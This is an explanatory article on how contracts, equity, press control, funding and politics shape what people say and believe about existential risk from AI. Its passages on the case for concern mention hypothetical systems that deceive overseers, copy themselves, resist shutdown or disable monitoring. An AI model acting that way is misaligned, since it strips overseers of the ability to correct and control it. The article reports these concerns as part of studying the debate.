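# Political influence on public statements and private beliefs about existential risk from AI

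## Existential risk claims and the people who make them

Political influence on claims about AI risk is the effect of money, careers, loyalty, party politics and strategy on what people say about the dangers of artificial intelligence, and sometimes on what they come to believe. The claims covered here are about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is a wider term for very large harm, whether or not humanity survives and recovers. Experts disagree widely about the size of the existential risk from AI. Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the probability is effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, as Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Many people on both sides work for, take money from or lobby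 an organisation with a stake in the answer.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The signatories drew more attention than the statement's wording. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center highlighted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed, as did professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. The Center confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact and noted that no leaders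 from Meta had signed.

The Center introduced its *Statement on AI Risk* (the page is now titled *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*) by explaining that people can find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. The statement was meant to help them overcome this obstacle. It was also meant to create common knowledge of how many experts take these risks seriously, so that each expert would know it and know that the others did too. The organisers, then, assumed that more people held the worry than voiced it. Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, also reported that the Center had persuaded major industry figures to go public with their concerns. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told him that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

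On the same day, the Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The list of names doesn't show whether it was, because a chief executive who is frightened of his product would sign, and so might one who wants customers to think it is immensely powerful.

A signature also reveals little about how worried the signatory is. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence instead of a long letter because more people could agree to it. They agreed from very different positions. Bengio has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%, and Hendrycks has put his figure above 80%, according to the quotations in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. (The book argues that the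 danger is extreme, and the page collects worried signatories, so it is no guide to the average expert.)

### The terms and the dispute

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. "Doom" may cover extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains, and speakers do not always say which they mean or by what date. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly spoiled its future in that time. Either number could be quoted as his p(doom). A single number also doesn't show what the speaker expects other people to do about the danger. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*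 distinguishes between thinking that the world cannot prevent a disaster and thinking that it can but won't.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, though people dispute whose intentions should count. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) observe in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that researchers in AI ethics also use "existential" for threats to the existence of particular people or communities.

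The core argument for concern starts from how companies train their models. They rely heavily on human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards what they approve of. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that this cannot work for superintelligence, because people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Developers could therefore end up with a system that pursues goals nobody intended and is better than they are at getting its way. Such a system might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of this outcome, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligence built with current methods and understanding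 "would go catastrophically wrong". Misuse, such as using AI to design a biological weapon, is a separate route to disaster that does not require the AI to have wrong goals.

The main reason for doubt is that this argument may rest on a mistaken picture of intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, however intelligent it is. LeCun adds that a very capable machine need not have any drive to preserve itself. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies to Pinker that newer models are plainly more intelligent than older ones in the ordinary sense of the word, and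 that if this continues they will eventually pass humans. Much of the disagreement depends on whether people picture advanced AI as a tool they control or as an agent they may be unable to control, a division Field found among the experts he surveyed.

### Who speaks, and what they stand to gain or lose

Bristow and colleagues describe how frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, can benefit from warnings about their own products. Talk of extinction makes the technology sound powerful, which helps with investors and recruits. It gives executives a central place in discussions of regulation, and it can draw attention away from copyright and surveillance. It may also lead to rules so burdensome that smaller rivals cannot keep up. This would be regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they should restrain. But the same talk can harm a company. Almost nobody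 would accept a one-in-ten risk of disaster from a plane or a drug, as Axios points out, and people outside the industry increasingly hear warnings about AI the same way. An alarmed legislature might restrict the business outright.

The safety community consists of the researchers, nonprofits and funders whose main concern is catastrophic risk from AI. Its budgets and influence grow when others share its concern, and someone who has worked on a problem for ten years will not be eager to hear that it is small. These incentives may explain less of the members' concern than they seem to, however, because people who were already worried are more likely to join. This is a selection effect, a pattern of opinion that comes from who joins, stays in or answers for a group rather than from anyone changing their mind. Members also complain that raising their concerns in good faith harms them socially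 and professionally.

Most academic machine-learning researchers study or build AI without specialising in its dangers. Excitement about AI can bring them grants, students and company partnerships, and strict regulation could limit what they may work on. They also have a reason to avoid sounding like science fiction, which could damage their scientific reputation. Unfamiliarity with AI safety, rather than incentives, could also explain low concern among researchers. Field found that many experts had little exposure to the field's basic ideas, and that the least familiar were the least concerned.

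AI ethics researchers work on harms that are already occurring, such as discrimination by automated systems, loss of privacy and mistreatment of workers. Many of them think that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from these harms, although people in the safety community dispute that. Bristow and colleagues report that companies penalised researchers for raising such issues and now invest in the safety community's concerns, or at least profess support for them. A researcher who was penalised has reason to be suspicious when a chief executive warns of extinction, but also has a professional interest in the warning being wrong. Both groups nonetheless distrust the companies' commitment to responsible development and support many of the same policies, so it is a caricature to describe them as two hostile camps, as Bristow and colleagues insist.

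Funders decide which of these people can afford to continue. Some funders have several interests. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and was an early investor in Anthropic.

Governments want the economic and military benefits of AI and do not want the blame for a disaster. TVW reports that US President Trump has stressed the need to win the AI race against China and has signed executive orders to limit regulation by the states. A government with that policy has reason to prefer experts who call the risk remote, though one that wanted wider powers over the industry would have reason to prefer experts who call it serious.

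Most of these groups could both gain and lose from public alarm. Knowing a speaker's employer therefore lets a reader see that the speaker may be under pressure, but often not in which direction. A speaker with no personal interest can still serve someone else's. Bristow and colleagues warn that well-meaning academics who talk about extinction can unintentionally promote the interests of companies. That possibility has no bearing on whether what the academics say is true.

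### Beliefs, statements and guesses about colleagues

When people argue about what "the experts think", they often fail to distinguish between what a researcher believes, what she says, and what she thinks her colleagues believe. Her belief, or private view, is what she would say if saying it could not harm her. Her public statements may match that view or differ greatly from it, and in either case she may be wrong about what her colleagues believe.

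In 2024, Hinton said his own impression was that the existential threat from AI was more than 50% likely. He did not usually say so, because other people thought the risk was lower, and he offered 10 to 20% as a figure that took account of the opinions of everyone he knew. Both numbers are now attributed to him. Axios gives 10 to 20%, while Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists him at about 50%. It is honest to move towards the views of well-informed colleagues, but if everyone does this and shares only the adjusted figure, a hundred similar estimates contain much less independent judgment than their number suggests.

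Preference falsification means stating in public a view that differs from one's private view because of social or material pressure, rather than out of respect for other people's judgment. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, alleged something close to this in a post that appears in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing for the press. Other, milder signs suggest that people expect candour to harm them. Bristow and colleagues declined to name anyone who had commented on their paper and withheld some of their references because the topic was sensitive. This shows that the three authors thought discretion wise, but not how many researchers hide their views.

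Mistaken guesses about colleagues can keep such silence going. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which each member of a group stays quiet because they believe nobody else shares their doubt. It could silence worried researchers in a department that seems unworried, or sceptics at a safety organisation where everyone else seems convinced. The 2023 statement was an attempt to correct such guesses, and it could have succeeded without changing anyone's mind about AI.

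### Political and evidential influence

Political influence is any effect on a statement or belief that comes from money, career, loyalty, party or strategy rather than from evidence. Evidential influence is an effect on a belief that comes from data or arguments bearing on whether the belief is true. Suppose a couple are about to buy a house. If a surveyor's moisture meter shows that the kitchen wall is wet and the couple think less of the house, the influence on their belief is evidential. If the estate agent tells them the wall is fine because he earns a commission only if they buy, the influence on his statement is political.

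An estate agent who tells a buyer not to worry about a damp wall may sincerely think, after twenty years of selling houses, that buyers worry too much about damp. His commission may have influenced that belief, and he may still be right about the wall. Similarly, showing that a statement about existential risk from AI has a political cause makes it weaker testimony, but the claim still has to be judged on the evidence.

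Nobody can independently check an estimate of existential risk from AI. The event has never happened, so there are no past cases to count, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that estimates depend on theoretical arguments and expert judgment, with no standard method for combining them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor strongly criticize such estimates in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, readers would ask for the evidence and ignore the number. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, but think that putting a number on a vague fear gives it undeserved authority. Their criticism should apply equally to a confident 0.01% and a confident 90%.

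Economists who need a value of p(doom) for their models have had to rely on public guesses. Growiec and Prettner split p(doom) into four component probabilities and chose values that would reproduce well-known experts' stated estimates. They took those estimates from a list on the website of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development. They acknowledged that their values were rough guesses and declined to make predictions from them. Still, whatever influenced the experts' statements also influenced the values in the model.

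Forecasters in other fields improve, or at least lose face, when events prove them wrong. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with vague expert predictions by defining the event, setting a deadline and waiting. Waiting is little use for human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Tetlock is now involved in a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of smaller disasters, starting at a thousand deaths, which people would survive to observe. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. It is uncertain how far a good record on smaller disasters would carry over to extinction. Meanwhile, the feedback forecasters get is attention, invitations, mockery or respect from other people, which doesn't depend on whether they were right.

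Most of the direct evidence that exists is held by the AI companies. They are the first to see how a new model behaves, including whether it breaks its instructions or tries to deceive its testers, and outsiders depend heavily on what they disclose. Even the US government relies on developers' consent to examine frontier models before release, because the arrangement is voluntary, according to TVW. The people best placed to judge the systems are therefore often paid to build them. A reader who discounts their warnings or reassurances for that reason has few independent observations to use instead.

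## Contracts, equity and press approval inside AI companies

An AI company can limit what its employees say about risk at every stage of employment. When they join, they sign a confidentiality agreement covering what they learn at work. While they work there, managers may review their papers before publication, and a communications department decides who may speak to journalists. When they leave, the company may offer them money to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise it. Throughout, anyone who wants to influence how the company behaves has a reason not to embarrass its leaders.

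Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements restrict different statements. Suppose an engineer leaves because she thinks her employer rushed the safety tests on a new model. A confidentiality agreement stops her from describing the tests, but she can still call the company reckless if she relies on public information. A non-disparagement clause stops her from calling it reckless even if all her evidence comes from a newspaper. Neither would normally stop her from saying that superintelligence could kill everyone, because that doesn't criticise anyone in particular. But the public has heard that general warning many times, and it doesn't have her knowledge of one company's systems and precautions, which the contracts restrict her from sharing.

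Equity gives the company a hold on people who have already left. Staff earn their stake in instalments and tend to regard each one as theirs once it has "vested". But a private company's shares have no open market, so holders must wait for a tender offer, when the company lets them sell. In July, a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just started his own company, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up OpenAI stake was a "huge proportion of my net worth" and that he was stressed about what would happen to it. He was talking about money rather than free speech, and he suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on their stakes, but someone in his position has a lot to lose from a quarrel with the company.

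### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's agreement for departing staff forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed violated it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

A few days later Vox (2024) published leaked documents that show how the process worked. A termination letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a general release if they wanted to keep their vested units. The release waived their legal claims against OpenAI and contained the promises of silence. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes clauses in which employees agreed to keep the terms secret "now and forever" and accepted liability for all damages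 to OpenAI from a breach. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review it, a company representative warned that refusing to sign "could impact your equity".

After another departing employee declined to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI threatened to exclude him from future tender offers instead of cancelling his units. He would then own equity he couldn't sell, and the company could still truthfully say it had never taken anybody's equity away. The incorporation papers of the company that held the equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell, and allowed it to reduce a dismissed employee's holding to zero. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

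Most people signed, which is understandable given the money at stake. An employee with $2 million of vested units who put the chance of losing them at only 5% faced an expected loss of $100,000 if she refused. Refusing would have preserved her right to criticise OpenAI, which she might never have wanted to use. Her signature and later silence are therefore poor evidence of whether she had anything damning to say.

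Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He also said that he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say about the company, and that he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining. His willingness to give up so much money just to be free to criticise OpenAI using public information is very strong evidence that he was sincere.

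Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the first report. He said that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would. He also said he had not known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier. Vox then reported that Altman had signed the incorporation papers in April 2023 and that Kwon had signed a termination letter containing the threat. Both men may have signed these documents without reading them, but OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge.

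On 23 May the company went further and promised former employees, in a memo quoted in a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles (2024), that it would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed. It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork and release people from existing ones, unless OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as releasing "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI made no comparably firm promise about tender offers. A spokesperson said that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change. CNBC later reported that in at least two tender offers former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity and current employees up to $10 million.

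Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how many people the non-disparagement agreements silenced. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 former employees might have signed, some of whom had gone on to senior jobs in government AI safety institutes. At the time, only five had publicly reported their release. Others may have been released without saying so. One former employee said he had kept quiet because the release still seemed to require him to conceal that the agreement had existed, and he had to write to the company for permission to mention it. Kelsey Piper, the reporter who broke the story, was confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the agreement widely, because all of the half-dozen or so people she had been in touch with before the change later told her they were free of it.

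The clause may have changed behaviour less than the outrage suggested. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and now runs research at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had signed it. She wrote in a reply to the same post that, as far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She had assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable criticism, and she had already sold her equity to avoid a conflict of interest. But she said that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticism of the labs beyond a few trusted people. She attributed this mainly to confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal powers, and a general wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. As examples of informal powers, she said a lab might be less keen to collaborate with a critic or might make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked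 there. Barnes is only one person, but she also thought OpenAI should never have used the clause, so she had no obvious reason to play down its effect.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the risks of AI ranged from entrenched inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They argued that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that employees were among the few people who could hold them to account.

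The signatories made four demands. Companies should stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and should not retaliate against critics through their vested equity. They should set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They should support a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets are protected. They should not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it first.

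Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two former ones. The only signatory to give his name while working at an AI company was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said that he had no particular complaint about his employers and had signed because staff at every lab needed this protection. The anonymous signatures show that these people expected to suffer for signing, but they don't show whether OpenAI would have punished them. The thirteen signatories are also a very small share of the workforce, and we can't tell from the letter what the rest thought.

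They may have had in mind the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's long-term safety team. By his own account, he sent the board a memo about weak security, received a formal warning for it, and was later told that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information, which he disputes. OpenAI later told the New York Times that his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

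Most objections to the letter concerned the fourth demand. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought it would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgment, which could be dangerous, and that product teams would stop inviting them to meetings. He also denied that the labs suppressed talk of risk. In his experience, staff constantly discussed p(doom) in public with their leaders' support, and were barred only from sharing confidential information. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that her colleagues regularly brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Google declined to comment.

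Achiam's point about p(doom) seems right but limited. In 2024, an OpenAI employee could say without losing his job that AI might kill everyone. It is much less clear that he could have said that OpenAI was making this more likely, and the signatories wanted protection for that kind of statement.

### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements, a fact that became public on LessWrong in the summer of 2024. Sam McCandlish (2024), a co-founder, said that Anthropic had included such terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had since decided that the practice conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He stressed that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity. He also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that the company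 regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" on this point.

Someone replying to McCandlish disputed that last remark and was very confident that the agreements had plainly forbidden at least one employee to mention them. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic wasn't claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. The company would also continue to honour mutual obligations, so some former staff presumably remained bound.

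Nanda confirmed that he had signed a non-disparagement clause when he left Anthropic in mid-2022. He had worked there for six months, had no equity to lose, and accepted a cash payment as part of the separation agreement. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him, which he thought unusually decent. The clause barred each side from publishing "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, with exceptions for whistleblowing under British law and for reports to the police or a regulator. Nanda wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and hadn't seriously considered leaving without signing.

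Refusing would have cost him an extra payment, whereas at OpenAI it could have cost people what they had already earned, which put them under much more pressure. In both cases, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee kept quiet because they were content or because of a contract.

After Anthropic freed him to talk, Nanda said that he had nothing very disparaging to report. He said he was broadly a fan of the company and had recommended its safety jobs to friends. His main worry was that it was too willing to advance AI capabilities, which would intensify the race between labs. He also said that he would seriously consider returning, so he had a reason to be polite even without a contract restricting what he said.

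### Review of research

Companies can also influence what researchers publish. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced a review of "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as emotion detection or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases reviewers asked authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. One senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems.

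Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, had left a few weeks earlier in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from training data. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google didn't tell her, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said that her team had submitted the paper for approval only a day before the deadline, when the rules required two weeks, and that the paper ignored relevant research. Those are ordinary reasons to hold back a paper, and some may be true, but they don't explain why Google made her departure immediate.

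In 2023 Altman also objected to university research. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who sat on OpenAI's board, published a paper with two colleagues that October. It credited Anthropic with delaying its chatbot and so avoiding the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release had seemed to spur. According to the New York Times, Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded her. He thought the paper was harmful to OpenAI while federal regulators were investigating the company, and he wrote that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work. She later alleged that Altman had lied to other directors to push her out. A person familiar with his thinking told the New Yorker that he had been ham-fisted in trying to have her removed but had not tried to manipulate the board.

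A company can reasonably expect some loyalty from its directors, but Toner had more protection than any employee, since she could vote to dismiss the chief executive who was complaining. (The board dismissed him in November, and he returned within days.) If he would reprimand a director over a few critical paragraphs in an academic paper, a junior researcher would probably hesitate to write similar ones.

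Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. In December, WIRED reported that he had concluded it was difficult to publish high-quality research there. In a parting message, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's de facto advocacy arm. Other sources told the magazine that the company had become reluctant to release work on AI's economic harms. Kwon responded in an internal memo that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but should build solutions as well as publish on the problems, because it was a leading actor in AI and not only a research institution. An OpenAI spokesperson said the economics team did rigorous work, including on where disruption might arise.

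None of these disputes was about extinction, and Gebru has long criticised the attention that extinction gets. But the disputes show that managers sometimes treat a research finding as a communications problem, and a paper concluding that the company's next model might escape human control would presumably be a bigger one. That doesn't mean companies routinely block such papers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published studies of their own models deceiving people or evading instructions, and publishing them can benefit a company that presents itself as careful. Outsiders see very few of the papers that fail review, so they can't tell how much research companies withhold.

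### Press permission and the wish to keep influence

Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. The same day, he rejected the account, still often repeated, that he had quit to denounce the company, and he added that Google had "acted very responsibly". He was 75 and had other reasons to retire. The episode provides no evidence that Google silenced him, but his explanation suggests that he had been weighing his words out of consideration for the company, even though he was one of the most eminent people in the field and had little to fear from a manager.

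For less eminent employees the process is more formal. In a 2025 online discussion, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind described how he thought it worked at large companies in general. Staff get permission to speak to journalists or appear on podcasts if the company trusts them not to produce an embarrassing headline. Communications departments often require the right to edit a podcast before it goes out, and hosts have a reason to cooperate because they usually want to interview other employees later. A researcher who causes trouble probably won't get permission the next time. He doubted that anyone would be fired for a single remark, but thought that repeatedly giving inflammatory interviews against instructions might well get someone fired.

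The DeepMind researcher said people adapt by choosing jargon that makes a poor headline, such as "self-exfiltration" for an AI escaping from its data centre, and by avoiding topics on which they couldn't say anything both true and worthwhile. He said only true things in interviews, but he thought audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind. He was sad that some listeners to a recent podcast of his might draw the wrong conclusions. His account is consistent with Jacob Coxon's later allegation about softened phrasing at Anthropic, though Coxon, unlike the researcher, did not regard the practice as normal corporate caution.

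He accepted these limits because interviews were a small part of his work. He thought he did more good by persuading colleagues to use safer techniques, which he could do only if they trusted him. Another participant in the discussion found this disturbing, arguing that listeners who hear a cheerful expert discuss technical progress conclude that the scientists have the problem under control. The critic added that if a company won't let its alignment researchers mention in passing that they would prefer the whole industry to stop, their presence makes the race look more respectable than they think it is. The critic also noted that at least one Anthropic researcher appeared able to say such things and keep his job.

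Both could be right, because the researcher was describing the benefit to his company's decisions and the critic the harm to public understanding. Outsiders can see the harm more easily than the benefit. A researcher who has moderated his statements for years to keep his influence may also find it hard to admit, even to himself, that he has very little influence.

Press control could also make the public record sound more alarmed. At a company whose leaders warn of catastrophe, the communications department might object just as strongly to a researcher telling reporters that the warnings are nonsense. But nearly all the documented complaints come from people who wanted to sound more alarmed or more critical. This could be because few optimists have been silenced, or because nobody has looked for them.

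### What whistleblower law covers

The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them came from lawful activity. A right to report securities violations, for example, is of little use to an employee who thinks a lawful product is too dangerous. Some of OpenAI's terms may have been unlawful, however. In July 2024 whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's agreements discouraged staff from reporting to federal authorities and made them waive their right to a reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such disclosures and that it had already changed its departure process.

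California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish these employees for reporting its activities, or use a contract to stop them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The activities need not be illegal. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed causes, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

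The law also lets an employee report some broken promises as violations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Under the older voluntary policies, an employee who saw her company skip a promised test usually had nothing illegal to report. Large developers must now also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response.

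The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act, but not interviews with journalists. A product engineer who discovers the same danger may not be covered, because managing such risks isn't her job, and would then have to rely on California's general law protecting reports of illegal conduct. Contractors are in a similar position.

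British law defines the danger more broadly. The part of the Employment Rights Act 1996 that Nanda's agreement mentioned protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety is "likely to be endangered". They need not work in safety, but they must disclose information, not merely an opinion, and the conditions for going to the press are much stricter than those for telling the employer or a regulator. The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower rules to people who report infringements of the Act, which again requires a breach.

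The law therefore protects an opinion about future risk only when it accompanies facts about a particular danger and goes to an approved recipient. A safety researcher in San Francisco who tells the attorney general that a model repeatedly disabled its monitoring software, and that her managers plan to release it anyway, has a good claim under SB 53. If she says on a podcast that she puts the chance of extinction at 30% and thinks her employer is raising it, the statute does not protect her.

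## What AI companies gain and lose by warning of catastrophe

A company can restrict which of its researchers talk to journalists while its chief executive says in public that AI might kill everyone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Most chief executives don't talk about their products this way, and people have offered three explanations for why some in AI do.

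On the self-interest explanation, warnings advertise a powerful product and invite rules that burden rivals. On the understatement explanation, executives and their staff are more frightened than they admit, and they tone it down for the company's sake. On the sincerity explanation, they say roughly what they believe. Each explanation makes predictions that outsiders can check:

| Explanation | Whom the company warns | When it warns | What it gives up |
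|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Investors, customers and legislators | When it is raising money or cheaper rivals appear | Nothing, and it backs rules that hurt rivals more |
| Understatement | Colleagues candidly, investors and journalists much less so | Less as it has more to lose | Something, but less than the fear would justify |
| Sincerity | Everyone, in much the same words | When evidence about the systems changes | Sales, speed or political favour |

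These motives can coexist in one company, and even in one person. An executive who believes his own warnings may also be pleased that they help sales.

### The case for self-interest

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team and now invests in AI start-ups, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Lobbyists could then use the fear to argue for licensing. Suppose a licence costs $5 million a year in audits and lawyers. A lab that spends $1 billion on training could easily afford it, but a ten-person start-up would have to close, and a volunteer project that gives its model away would have no revenue to pay for it.

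The same month, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Sam Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture through "massive corporate lobbying". He thought if they succeeded, a handful of companies would control AI, which he regarded as the real catastrophe. Hassabis rejected the accusation.

The events of 2023 fit this story quite well. In February Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model, which leaked to the public within days. In a memo leaked on 4 May, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source developers. Twelve days later Altman asked the US Senate to license the most capable models.

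The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry's power, argues that talk of existential risk makes flawed systems look all-powerful, which encourages investment and the idea that America must keep such systems from China. It also thinks that the people most vocal about their fears have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. This is hard to dispute, since people who feared AI founded both OpenAI and Anthropic. But these claims are about the effects of warnings, and could be true whether or not those who issue them believe what they say.

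Ng and LeCun had commercial interests too. Ng's start-ups benefit from free models and light regulation, and LeCun's employer was the largest company giving its models away. Their argument about licensing costs is still sound, as long as the rules apply to small developers.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar charge against Anthropic. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, had just published an essay in which he wrote that he was deeply afraid. He compared himself to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark thought that people who looked closely at AI would find a real creature. Sacks responded that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups.

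Clark called the attack perplexing. Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements.

This is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, but a weaker one to a charge Sacks could have made instead, that Anthropic wanted to burden its large rivals. Anthropic already had the kind of safety framework that SB 53 requires, and a rule is least burdensome to a company that already follows it. However, a company that sincerely thought frameworks were important would also have written one early and wanted everyone else to do the same.

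Anthropic uses fear in its advertising. In July 2026 it ran a commercial during a World Cup quarter-final that showed a burning house and then a cemetery, while a voice asked who would hit the brakes if necessary. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) called it "one heck of a marketing strategy", and Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire. The commercial presents Anthropic as the company that takes such questions seriously, which is more useful to it than looking powerful. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei has said that businesses want models they can control and understand. If he is right, a reputation for worrying about safety is valuable to Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses.

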